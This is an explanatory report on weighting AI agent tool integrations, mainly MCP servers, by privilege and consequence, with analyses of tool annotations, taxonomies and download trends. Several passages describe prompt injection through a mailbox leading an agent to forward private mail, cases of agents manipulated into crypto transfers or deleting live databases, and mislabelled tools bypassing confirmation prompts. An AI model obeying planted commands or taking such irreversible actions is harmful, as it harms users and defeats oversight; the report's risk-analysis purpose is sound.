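# Weighting agent integrations by the privileges and consequences they grant

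## What is an agent integration, and why does counting them say little?

A large language model on its own produces text, so it can draft an email but not send it. An AI agent is a large language model set up to carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. Each tool is one function, such as "read file" or "send payment". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* breaks an agent down into the model, its tools and the written instructions that govern its behaviour.

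An integration is any connection that gives an agent tools for an outside system, such as a database, a mail account or a bank. Most integrations now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to agents that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers one or more tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls MCP the de facto standard and reports its use in business, finance, law and software development.

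Developers publish many of these servers openly, so anyone can count the tools on them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected about 177,000. Such a count is a poor measure of how much agents can do, partly because of how a tool call works.

### One request, from the user to the outside system and back

*Understanding MCP servers*, the Model Context Protocol's introductory page, uses the running example of a user who asks an AI application for a holiday in Barcelona. In the protocol's architecture, the application is the "host". It runs a separate software "client" for each MCP server, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent.

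Before the model acts, each client requests a list of tools from its server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, gives the example of `get_weather`, whose only input is a city name or zip code. The model receives these descriptions along with the user's request.

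The model then selects a tool. It only outputs text in a fixed format, giving the tool's name and a value for each input. The client sends this text to the server, which checks the inputs, contacts the outside system (such as a weather service, an airline or a hotel) and returns the result, for instance that New York is at 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes the result to the model, which selects another tool or stops. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow by this cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome.

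In the Barcelona example, the model calls `searchFlights` and `checkWeather`, and later `bookHotel`, `createCalendarEvent` and `sendEmail`. The first two only return information, while the other three book a room, change a calendar and email other people. All five calls have the same form, in which the model sends a tool name and some inputs and receives a result. Apart from optional labels that a server's author may attach, the protocol doesn't distinguish a forecast from a hotel booking, so a program that counts tools counts all five equally.

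The MCP standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The NSA finds that many MCP products make the user click "allow" before an action, while some have no way to build in such approvals. It also finds that a server the user has already approved can often gain new functions without a fresh approval, so even an accurate list of an agent's tools can go out of date without its owner noticing.

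The hotel and the mail service also need to establish on whose behalf a request is made. They do this with a credential, which is a key, token or login that proves to a system what its holder may do. A credential's scope is the stated limit on what it permits. The MCP standard allows a server to list only the tools that match the caller's scopes. But scopes can be very wide. NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers keep their code in repositories. Once the user grants blanket access, the tools may read and write in all of that user's repositories, private and public, even if the task concerns only one. A malicious tool could use this access to copy private code into a public repository.

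### Reach, autonomy and ability

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. Stein writes that "Tools define an AI agent's action space." Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds the permissions on those tools. IMDA's definition is better because an agent's access can depend on credentials as well as tools. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies a login, or through a code-execution tool if the user supplies access tokens. Without the login, the browser tool can't open anything in that Drive.

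An agent's reach is the set of things it can read or change through its integrations. Three tools that connect to the same Google Drive add three to a count of integrations, but they all reach the same files.

An agent's reach is distinct from its autonomy, which is how far it proceeds without a person's involvement. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent in several configurations. In one, the agent can search and read any file on its own initiative to diagnose a fault, but it cannot write anything or contact outside systems, so it has a small action space and a good deal of autonomy. In another, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or according to a fixed procedure, so it has a larger action space and little autonomy. Autonomy depends on how the agent is configured, as Stein illustrates with Anthropic's coding agent,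 Claude Code, which can run through many steps from a single prompt. Claude Code also has a mode that skips permission checks altogether, which increases its autonomy without adding any tools.

The distinction between reach and autonomy matters because they affect different components of risk. IMDA lists access to sensitive data, the power to modify things and the difficulty of undoing a modification as factors in the severity of an accident, and autonomy and task complexity as factors in its likelihood. It lists contact with outside systems under both, since data can leak out that way and hostile text can come in.

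The model's ability is a separate matter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats a system's capabilities as the upper limit on what it can do. Its "affordances", the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that people give it, help determine how close it gets to that limit. Permissions then narrow what it can do with an affordance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The same model could run both, and they expect a single model's profile to vary hugely with the tools and environment developers give it.

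Reach and ability can't be fully separated. A narrow tool, such as one that transfers a single cryptocurrency, itself limits what the agent can do, but a stronger model will find more to do than a weaker one with a web browser or a tool that runs code. What the agent can reach in practice therefore depends partly on the model. A measure of reach describes the access an agent has, while tests of the model are needed to show whether it can use that access.

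### Two agents

Agent A has 40 tools, all read-only lookups, such as the weather, train times, exchange rates and a library catalogue. Agent B has three tools, which read a mailbox, send email and transfer money. By a simple count, A ranks far above B.

This is backwards for anyone who wants to know what could go wrong. If A gives its user the wrong train time, the user may miss a train. That harm is real, but the user had a chance to notice the error before acting on it. If B makes a mistake, money has already left the account or a letter has already reached the wrong person.

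Language models can mistake text they read for instructions, so an attacker can plant commands in a web page or an email, which is called "prompt injection". Stein points out that an agent can act on such commands only if it has tools to do so. Agent A might read a planted command and give its user a misleading answer. Agent B's mailbox accepts messages from strangers, and its other tools can carry out commands in those messages. By reading the mailbox and sending email, B could forward private correspondence to an attacker without moving any money. This danger comes from the combination of tools, so inspecting each tool separately would miss it, and giving A a forty-first lookup would not bring A any closer to it.

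Stein cites actual cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in which agents mistakenly deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes the mistakes to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. Those tools were surely necessary for the harm but not its whole cause, since the model also had to go wrong. Stein makes the same point elsewhere in the paper, saying that the tendency to misbehave comes from the model, while the tools determine whether it turns into harm.

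Read-only access can still cause harm. A lookup sends its inputs to whoever runs the service, and some lookups return information that should stay private. If one of A's forty tools opened patients' records, A could do serious damage without changing a single entry. IMDA lists access to sensitive data as a risk factor in its own right, which is sounder than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's approach. They grade agents by "efficacy", meaning their causal impact on their surroundings, and give an agent that can only observe the lowest grade in every kind of environment, which comes close to treating it as harmless. B still ranks well above A as described, because of what B's tools do.

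Counts also depend on how developers package tools. A developer could split "send email" into "create draft", "add recipient" and "send", and B would have five tools with no more reach than before. Conversely, IMDA describes agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser, which lets them do anything a person can do by scrolling, clicking and typing. That one tool could perform all forty of A's lookups and, with the right logins, everything B's three tools do. The number of tools is also a poor guide to how hard they are to manage. OpenAI reports that some agents handle more than 15 distinct tools successfully, while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap.

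A count of published tools is still a fair indication of how much developers are building and for which systems, but it is misleading as a measure of power or danger.

### Four things that a count runs together

Take B's payment tool. There are four separate questions to ask about it, and people often answer one of them when they mean another.

Suppose the function accepts any amount and any payee. Going by its description alone, the tool can pay any sum to anyone.

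What B can do also depends on what its credential permits. Suppose the bank has issued a token that allows payments of up to $200 a day to five named payees. B then cannot empty the account, no matter what the function would accept or what an attacker writes in an email. A credential can also permit far more than the task requires, as with GitHub.

Integrations differ in how often the agent uses them. B might pay one bill a month or a thousand a day. Frequency matters because each payment is another chance for error, but it is a poor measure of severity, since an agent that calls a tool only once a year could delete a database with that call.

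Integrations also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. Paying $200 to the wrong one of five regular suppliers is a nuisance that a phone call can probably fix. The same sum matters more to a household near its overdraft limit than to a company.

Each of these answers can change without the others changing, and the evidence for each is in a different place. The tool's description is on the server, often in public. The credential is usually private to the user and the bank. Records of use belong to whoever runs the agent, so outsiders usually rely on download counts instead. Stein acknowledges that these count installations rather than calls, and that they miss ready-made connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot. Nobody can determine harm from the tool alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* that a classification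 of tools by risk will depend on the conditions in which people deploy them.

Two common terms correspond to these questions. Privilege is what an integration is permitted to do, which depends on both the tool and the credential. Consequence is how large an effect an agent's permitted action has, and on whom.

### Weighting instead of counting

The alternative to counting integrations is to weight each one by what it permits and the consequences of its use. OpenAI already advises developers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it requires and what its financial impact is. It also advises them to use the rating to trigger automatic steps, such as a pause for checks. There is less agreement on a full list of criteria. In January 2025, NIST convened about 140 experts to discuss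 how to classify agent tools. They came up with seven approaches, including function, access, risk, autonomy and ease of monitoring, but did not settle on one. Some suggested that combining several was promising.

The dimensions that bear most directly on reach include whether an integration can change something or only return information, whether its changes can be undone, and whether it can move money. The others are whether it can affect machines in the physical world or the servers and networks that other people depend on, how much errors in its field of work can harm others, and how far its credentials exceed what the task requires. These dimensions overlap a good deal. A bank transfer, for example, changes something, moves money and is often hard to reverse, so anyone who scores A and B by adding up the dimensions has to take care not to count the same danger in B several times.

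## How can a tool that only reads be told from one that changes things?

A natural first step in weighting is to separate tools that only read, such as agent A's lookups, from tools that change something, such as agent B's email and payment tools. To classify each tool, an official body can draw up categories, the tool's author can attach a label, or an analyst can read the code. All three methods give the same answer for a weather forecast, but they differ when a tool accepts open-ended instructions or when its author is careless or dishonest.

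### Two taxonomies from a US workshop

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, published two taxonomies of agent tools in August 2025, following NIST's January workshop. NIST describes the seven approaches that participants raised:

- Functionality: what actions the tool enables.
- Access patterns: whether the tool can reach outside resources, and whether it can have permission to write.
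- Risk: how severe the possible harms are, how much they depend on the tool, and whether its effects linger or allow reversal.
- Reliability: whether the tool works dependably, and whether a given model can use it consistently.
- Modality: the form in which the model uses the tool, such as plain text or commands to a robot.
- Monitoring: how easily people can observe the tool's effects, for example in existing logs.
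- Autonomy: how much discretion the agent has in using the tool without the user.

CAISI's taxonomies develop the first two. One sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. Perception tools, such as an internal database or an internet search, let a model observe its surroundings. Reasoning tools include calculators, path-finding models and memory. Action tools affect the environment directly, and CAISI divides them into seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, phone calls to people, and interaction with other agents.

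The categories of perception and action only roughly separate tools that read from tools that change things, because they are based on what a tool is for. A tool that saves a note for later is classed as memory, under reasoning, although it writes something that persists. A calendar is classed under action, even if the agent only checks for a free afternoon. A weighting scheme needs to be based on what a call can change.

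CAISI's other taxonomy addresses that directly. It is a grid of permissions against environments, with an example of an agent system in each cell:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Looking up passages in a document collection | Using one application through its own interface | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted environment | A "deep research" agent that reads the web | Using a web browser | Using a whole computer |

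The open internet is the standard example of an untrusted environment, because of prompt injection. The middle column is the grid's best feature, because many developers grant something between no write access and unlimited write access. They offer a tool with a few fixed operations, or put limits around a general one such as code execution. CAISI suggests that others add finer gradations of write permission. However, the grid's examples are whole agent systems, and it has no procedure for deciding which column a given published tool belongs in.

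### Labels from the tool's author

MCP asks the author. Since March 2025 the standard has included optional labels called annotations, by which a server describes its own tools. Apart from a display title there are four, each of which is either true or false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* gives their definitions and defaults, and a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog matches each one to a decision:

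| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Whether to skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, not just additions | True | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Whether to retry after a failure |
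| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True | Whether to check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool might change or destroy things, do so again on a second call, and return hostile text. The client will therefore ask for some unnecessary confirmations, but that is less harmful than letting a deletion through without one.

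The purpose of `idempotentHint` is the least obvious. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that pays an invoice but never receives the confirmation, so it tries again and the supplier gets paid twice. If the payment tool ignores repeated requests, the agent can safely retry.

Three examples show how the labels work together. A web search is read-only and open-world, and the destructive and idempotent labels hardly matter for it because they concern tools that modify something. A tool that adds an event to the user's own calendar is not read-only, but it is not destructive either, because it only adds. It is not idempotent, because calling it twice creates two events, and it is closed-world as long as it stays within that calendar. A tool that deletes a file from the user's disk is destructive but idempotent, because repeating the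 call has no further effect.

Sending an email is harder to label, because the definitions differ. Under MCP's definition, an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so the tool's developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* tie the label to irreversible outcomes, including messages that the sender can't undo, so there it should be true. Anthropic's review criteria apply it to tools that "modify or delete data". A count of tools labelled destructive could therefore mix different properties. `readOnlyHint` is a better basis for comparison, since sending an email is not read-only under either MCP's or OpenAI's definition.

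The meaning of "open world" also varies. OpenAI tells developers to set that label to false for a tool confined to a private account, even one hosted by another company. Agent B's mailbox reader would seem to qualify for false, although any stranger can write to the mailbox. The MCP blog's safer advice is to treat anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

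### The dispute over trust

A server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and delete the user's files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. He wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but that it was unclear how a client would use an untrusted flag. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

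The standard is a compromise. It defines all annotations as hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The client decides how much to trust each server.

The maintainers answer the objection by distinguishing a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. A guarantee that a tool can't send data out should come from network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access. Labels can still be useful alongside such controls. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base rules on their labels, and the software that enforces those rules can check the labels against other evidence.

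The reply is sound, but it concedes a good deal. The defaults already assume the worst, so a label adds information only when it makes a tool look safer, and a dishonest author would choose that label. Labels from an unknown server are therefore no use to a cautious client, and Hosmer was right about security decisions. The objection matters less for a census of tools, because a few dishonest labels among tens of thousands of tools would barely change the total. Carelessness and missing labels are the larger problem there.

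Few clients made much use of the labels when the blog post appeared in March 2026. Most took the user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it. None let users filter tools by annotation, and the nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than the MCP standard offers.

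### How many tools have labels, and who requires them?

Estimates of how many tools have annotations differ widely. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official MCP registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In a smaller, hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so studies of well-known servers will tend to overstate how common annotations are.

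*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that 325 of 1,856 tools had annotations, which leaves 82% without. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers, which run on the operator's machines instead of the user's, and found that only 26% had no annotations. However, one publisher dominates that sample.

Afsar also found that labelling was all or nothing. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none. A missing label therefore reflects the author's habits and is little evidence of what the tool does. This makes it hard to count tools by label. Applying the cautious defaults to unlabelled tools would class 1,626 of Afsar's 2,766 tools as "possibly destructive" regardless of what they do, while leaving unlabelled tools out would limit the count to tools from authors who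 label.

The labels have not changed. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. One would mark secrets, and another, written by staff from GitHub and OpenAI, would mark how trustworthy and sensitive data is. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April to consider such ideas, but the group can only make recommendations. The charter lists four draft proposals under discussion.

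None of these proposals has been adopted, and the vocabulary is still the four hints of March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision of the standard, includes no new annotation. In late November 2026, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals contained none of the proposals either.

The directories where users find integrations have moved faster. OpenAI checks annotations before it lists a server in the directory shared by ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A developer's forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a rejection in which OpenAI asked for an explicit true or false on every tool. According to the post, OpenAI's reference pages require `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` but leave `idempotentHint` optional. OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* says developers must now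 explain their annotations in writing before submitting.

Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and the applicable read-only or destructive hint. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user to confirm each call, but it always prompts the user before running destructive ones, so mislabeling a destructive tool as read-only can remove that safeguard.

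These requirements should improve coverage among listed servers, but they don't apply to unlisted ones, which users can still connect without any directory's review. Review is also a limited check on whether labels are accurate. OpenAI periodically rescans each server's tool definitions, but it keeps no copy of the code behind them, and a change to the code takes effect before any scan can detect it. An author could therefore change what a tool does without changing its label. Anthropic scans every submission automatically, but its reviewers run a functional test of each tool only for the listings it selects for "Verified" status.

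### Reading the code instead

An analyst with the source code doesn't have to rely on the author's label. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the code of 2,562 servers listed on MCP Market, a public directory. Their program parsed the code and searched it for calls to functions on a list sorted by the resource each function uses. Network functions open connections to other machines, system functions start other programs or change settings, and file functions open, read or write files.

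They found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls in 1,237 (48%) and file calls in 613 (24%). Calls that handle memory directly appeared in only 25.

Li and colleagues also break these results down by field and popularity. These tables count servers, although their heading, "API call distribution", suggests that they count API calls, which are requests from one piece of software to another. The row for the most popular group, with over 50,000 stars on GitHub, shows one file entry, one network entry and one system entry but a total of 1, which makes sense only if the total is the number of servers. The totals for all the popularity groups also add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers studied.

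This changes one of the paper's conclusions. Li and colleagues report 1,837 calls from servers with 0 to 10 stars, far more than from any other group, and infer that less popular servers tend to use dangerous functions more aggressively. But 1,837 is the number of servers in that group. System calls appear in 45% of servers with 0 to 10 stars, 68% of those with 101 to 1,000 and 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000. File calls rise from 20% to 52% to 62% across the same groups. So more popular servers are more likely to make system and file calls, perhaps because larger projects contain more code. Network calls show no steady trend.

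The categories are also too coarse to separate reading from changing. The file category includes both `read()` and `write()`, and a network call could fetch a forecast or transfer money. Looking at the particular function doesn't always help either. In their case studies, Li and colleagues identify `post`, a common function for sending data to a web address, both in a server that publishes tweets and in one that searches the web. Anthropic's review criteria treat the web's POST method as unsafe and its GET method as safe. That rule is reasonable for reviewers, but applied mechanically it would probably class the search server as one that writes.

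The results are also per server, so one tool that starts programs puts its whole server in the "system" group, along with any harmless lookups it offers. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) addresses this with SCAN-MCP, which uses a language model to match each tool's listing to the code that carries it out, then extracts the relevant part of that code. The matching is difficult because developers write servers in many programming languages and declare their tools in many ways.

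Checking a tool's code can also reveal that its description is misleading. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) classifies mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code. In one type, "state mutation", the code makes lasting changes that the description omits. Such omissions can mislead both people who judge tools by their descriptions and the language models that researchers use to classify tools in bulk.

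Even a perfect reading of a server's code can't show what happens inside the outside systems it calls. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a flight booking, which is a single operation for the agent but a series of hidden steps for the airline. Remote servers are a further difficulty because their operators need not publish any code. By Afsar's count, 49.7% of the servers in the official registry in August 2026 were available only remotely, and 43.6% only for local installation. Six weeks earlier, local-only servers had outnumbered remote-only ones.

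### Three hard cases

Whether a search that leaves a log counts as read-only depends on the definition. MCP defines read-only tools as having no side effects beyond using computing resources and creating no data "in any system". Taken literally, this would exclude almost every online lookup, since web services routinely record the requests they receive. Under OpenAI's review requirements, a tool that writes logs is also not read-only. But OpenAI's plugin guidelines allow the label for a tool that only retrieves data and changes nothing "outside the conversation".

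A tool that writes a record as part of its own job is best classed as not read-only, but the routine records of an outside service shouldn't count. If those records counted, the read-only class would be nearly empty and useless for weighting. Logs can still endanger privacy, and that risk calls for a separate weight. Li and colleagues point out that the operator of a web search server could record every query and build a detailed profile of the user's interests.

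A login is hard to classify for a different reason. CAISI classes it as an action, along with digital wallets and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to keep programs out. Yet logging in changes very little in the outside system beyond opening a session. It mainly affects what the agent can reach, as with the browser tool and the Google Drive. Scoring the login as a small write would miss this, so it is better to weight what the login gives access to.

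The hardest case is a tool that accepts any command. The Model Context Protocol standard includes an example called `execute_sql`, whose inputs are a region and the text of a query in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A query that begins with SELECT normally returns records, while one that begins with DELETE removes them. The label applies to the tool rather than to each call, so the tool's developer has to choose one value for both kinds of query.

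Because the tool can modify data, it can't be labeled read-only under MCP's definition. Under OpenAI's rule, it must also be labeled destructive, even if only some uses have irreversible effects. These labels correctly describe the most the tool could do, but a tool that has only ever produced sales reports gets the same labels as one that people use to delete customer accounts. Web browsers and tools that run code raise the same problem.

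One remedy is to split the tool into one that reads and one that writes. Anthropic requires this and rejects any tool that accepts both safe and unsafe web methods, even if its description explains which are which. But it accepts tools that take free-form queries if the description names the target service. Another remedy would be to label each call once the query is known. The annotations group's charter lists this as an open question.

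The most dependable remedy is for the owner to connect `execute_sql` to the database with a read-only credential. The database will then reject a DELETE command, regardless of the tool's label or who wrote the query.

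## How many published tools can act, and how fast is that share growing?

Many tools lack labels or public code, so Stein had a language model classify tools from their published descriptions, then tracked their downloads over 16 months. By this method, 36% of published tools can act on an outside system. These tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in late 2024 to 65% in early 2026.

The first figure measures what developers have published, while the other two measure what people install. Each depends on choices that could move it by many points.

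### How Stein collected and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, similar to a "like", then added servers from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and from two well-known lists. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers without stars, then used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. Stein also kept only servers whose readme, the introductory file of a repository, clearly described their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine per server.

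The tools come from readme files, so the collection leaves out any tool the readmes don't mention and can include tools that no longer work. There may be many of these broken tools. Of the 400 servers in Afsar's random draw, 53 needed credentials and 150 failed to start. Two-thirds of the hand-picked set started, so the failure rate among Stein's starred servers could well be lower.

To estimate use, Stein matched servers to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries for JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total, had a match. Together they offered 42,498 tools and had 78 million downloads.

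Stein listed each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for servers that existed by then and in February 2026 for newer ones. If a server offered only lookups in January 2025 and gained write tools that summer, the data would treat it as having had the write tools all along. The trend therefore reflects changes in which servers people download and can't show existing servers gaining new powers.

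Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted each tool into a category from CAISI's functional taxonomy, using the tool's name, description and inputs, along with a summary of its server. Stein's instructions gave `get_database_records` as an example of perception, `calculate_statistics` as reasoning and `execute_trade` as action. The oddities of CAISI's scheme carry over, so "action" is close to "not read-only" but doesn't match it exactly.

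Stein checked the model against 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning, who each labelled 100 items without seeing its answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools. Stein also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. This statistic measures how far several people agree with one another beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and Pₑ is the share who would agree if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Stein's proportions are about 51% perception, 13% reasoning and 36% action. Random labels in those proportions would match about 40% of the time (0.51² + 0.13² + 0.36²). A kappa of 0.7 would then mean that raters agreed about 82% of the time, since (0.82 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.7. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

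This is a good result for such loose categories, although people still disagree on about one label in five. Errors at a steady rate would tend to make a trend look smaller. If the model mislabelled 10% of action tools and 10% of the others, a true rise from 20% to 70% would appear as a rise from 26% to 66%. But this assumes that errors are spread evenly across downloads, which is doubtful when a few servers account for most downloads.

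### The rise in downloads

The increase from 27% to 65% took place between November 2024 and February 2026. The share rose more steeply, from 21% to 71%, among "official" servers, which are published by registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe, Google and GitHub. Official servers offer 8,469 of the tools, under 5%, but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The shift towards action therefore extends beyond hobbyists' projects.

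Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year, so downloads of perception tools also rose enormously. As the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65%, the number of action tool downloads for every download of another tool rose from 0.37 to 1.86. The growth factor for action tools was therefore about five times that for all other tools.

Stein's blog post for the institute gives a starting share of 24%, with the same end point and the same 16 months, and doesn't explain why the starting share differs from the paper's. The post probably uses an earlier version of the data, because several of its other figures also differ slightly from the paper's, and some stop in January 2026 while the paper's continue to February. Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024, and there were so few downloads that month that a small revision could move the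 starting share by several points. Starting from 24%, action tools grew about six times as much as the rest instead of five, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The rise also seems to have slowed well before the data ended. Action tools made up 64.8% of downloads over the whole period, almost exactly their final share. This overall figure mostly reflects the later months, because total downloads were only five to six times the final month's 14 million. If the share had still been climbing steeply in those months, the overall figure would be clearly lower than 65%. Stein's fitted trend line also levels off, but Stein chose a type of curve that always does, so the fit adds little evidence.

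According to Stein, growth came mainly from tools for particular software products at first, and later from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, notably Playwright, Microsoft's server for web browsing. Stein separately classified each server as narrow-purpose, if it works within one defined service, or general-purpose, if it gives access to something open-ended such as the web. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved action tools. Narrow-purpose servers accounted for 95% of perception downloads. People found this distinction harder to apply, agreeing with the model on 72% of servers, with a kappa of only 0.3.

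The general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21% throughout, even as users increasingly chose those servers. Action tools could likewise have kept a steady share of published tools while their use grew. The 36% is a single figure for the whole collection, so it doesn't show whether a tool published in 2026 is more likely to act than one published in 2024.

### How the unit changes the answer

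Stein's data give three answers to the question of how much of the tool supply can act:

| What counts as one | Share that can act |
|---|---|
| A published tool | 36% |
| A published server, if it has at least one action tool | 58% (11,174 of 19,388) |
| A tool, each time someone downloads its server | 65% |

The server figure is higher than the tool figure because most servers mix action and perception tools. A server that edits files, for example, usually offers a way to read them too. One action tool puts a server in the 58%, while its other tools still count as perception tools in the tool figure.

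The third row covers only the fifth of servers that have download data. About 64% of these have at least one action tool, compared with 56% of the rest. That gap is too small to explain much of the difference between 36% and 65%, so most of that difference probably comes from the weighting by downloads.

Since downloads measure installs rather than calls, Stein assumes that each install equals one use of every tool on the server. For example, if a server for customer records has nine tools that read and one that writes, 1,000 installs count as 9,000 uses of perception tools and 1,000 uses of an action tool, so action makes up 10% of the server's weight.

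An agent might always look up one record and then correct it, so half of its calls would be writes. Another owner might use the same server only for sales reports and never write anything. The download data would be identical in both cases, but all 1,000 installs gave an agent the power to change customer records.

The assumption also favours servers with many tools. Suppose people also install a browser server 1,000 times, and that 15 of its 20 tools act. The combined action share of the two servers depends on the method:

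| Method | Calculation | Action share |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool counts once per install, as in Stein's study | (1,000 + 15,000) / (10,000 + 20,000) | 53% |
| Every install counts once, divided equally among its tools | (10% + 75%) / 2 | 42.5% |
| Every install counts once, as action if any tool acts | 2,000 / 2,000 | 100% |

In the first row, the browser server has twice the weight of the other because it has twice as many tools. If its developer merged the 15 action tools into five that do the same work, the server would have ten tools and the combined share would fall from 53% to 30%, although agents could do just as much as before. Stein's results show the same effect for scientific research servers, which receive 3% of server downloads but only 1% when each install counts once per tool.

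The last of the three methods is the most useful for measuring reach, since a single write tool is enough to let an agent change something. It is also the crudest, because it gives the customer database and the browser equal weight.

Download counts are an uneven measure of use. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine (a temporary simulated computer) may reinstall its servers each time, while someone who installs a server once and uses it every day adds a single download. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. As a check, Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's usage records, which include remote servers. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads and 80% of use on Smithery, so the downloads lean somewhat towards developers.

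The absence of remote servers from download data is likely to matter more over time. Afsar found that between 14 July and 22 August 2026, the number of remote-only servers in the official registry grew by 70%, while the number available only for local installation grew by 26%. A download trend for late 2026 would miss much of that growth.

### A few servers carry most of the weight

On NPM, the top 1% of servers (13 servers) account for 79% of downloads. On PyPI, the top 13 account for 43%. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could therefore affect the results.

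If one server carried 20% of the download-weighted total, and the model had labelled half of its tools as action when they only read, correcting those labels would lower the overall action share by ten percentage points. Agreement of 81% on randomly chosen tools does little to rule out such an error, because a random sample of 100 tools might not include any from the most popular servers.

People could check by hand every tool on the 26 servers at the top of the two libraries. Servers with download data have 11 tools on average, so these 26 would have fewer than 300 in total. Checking them would improve the trend estimate more than adding thousands of labels on obscure servers.

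Each server's list of tools is fixed in the data, so the rise from 27% to 65% has to come from people switching between servers. Because a handful of servers receive most of the downloads, the rise may reflect the popularity of browser control more than a general willingness to let agents act.

A plain count of tools avoids this dependence on popular servers, but a single publisher with many tools can distort it. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of remote servers, one publisher supplied 45% of the tools. Among tools whose servers set a value for the "destructive" label, 20% were not marked read-only. Excluding that publisher raises the figure to 31%.

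The 31% is fairly close to Stein's 36%, although it comes from a different set of servers and relies on labels that only some tool authors filled in. Authors declared a destructive operation for only 3.1% of the tools in the census, and leaving out the large publisher barely changes that share. Most tools that can change something therefore have no such declaration.

### A count by GitHub stars

In September 2025, the AI Disclosures Project published an earlier analysis, which the technology publisher O'Reilly (2025) reprinted. The analysis covers 2,874 servers from Pulse, another MCP directory, and measures their popularity by GitHub stars. A language model sorted the servers into 15 categories by name and description, and people then reviewed the 50 most popular, which had about 70% of the stars.

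In 13 of the 15 categories, the most popular servers could both read and write. The exceptions were finance and "database and search", where read-only access was common. The analysis attributes this to the need to keep such data intact, which is plausible, though many search servers have no reason to write anything. Almost no servers in any category were write-only, presumably because an agent usually has to look something up before it can change it.

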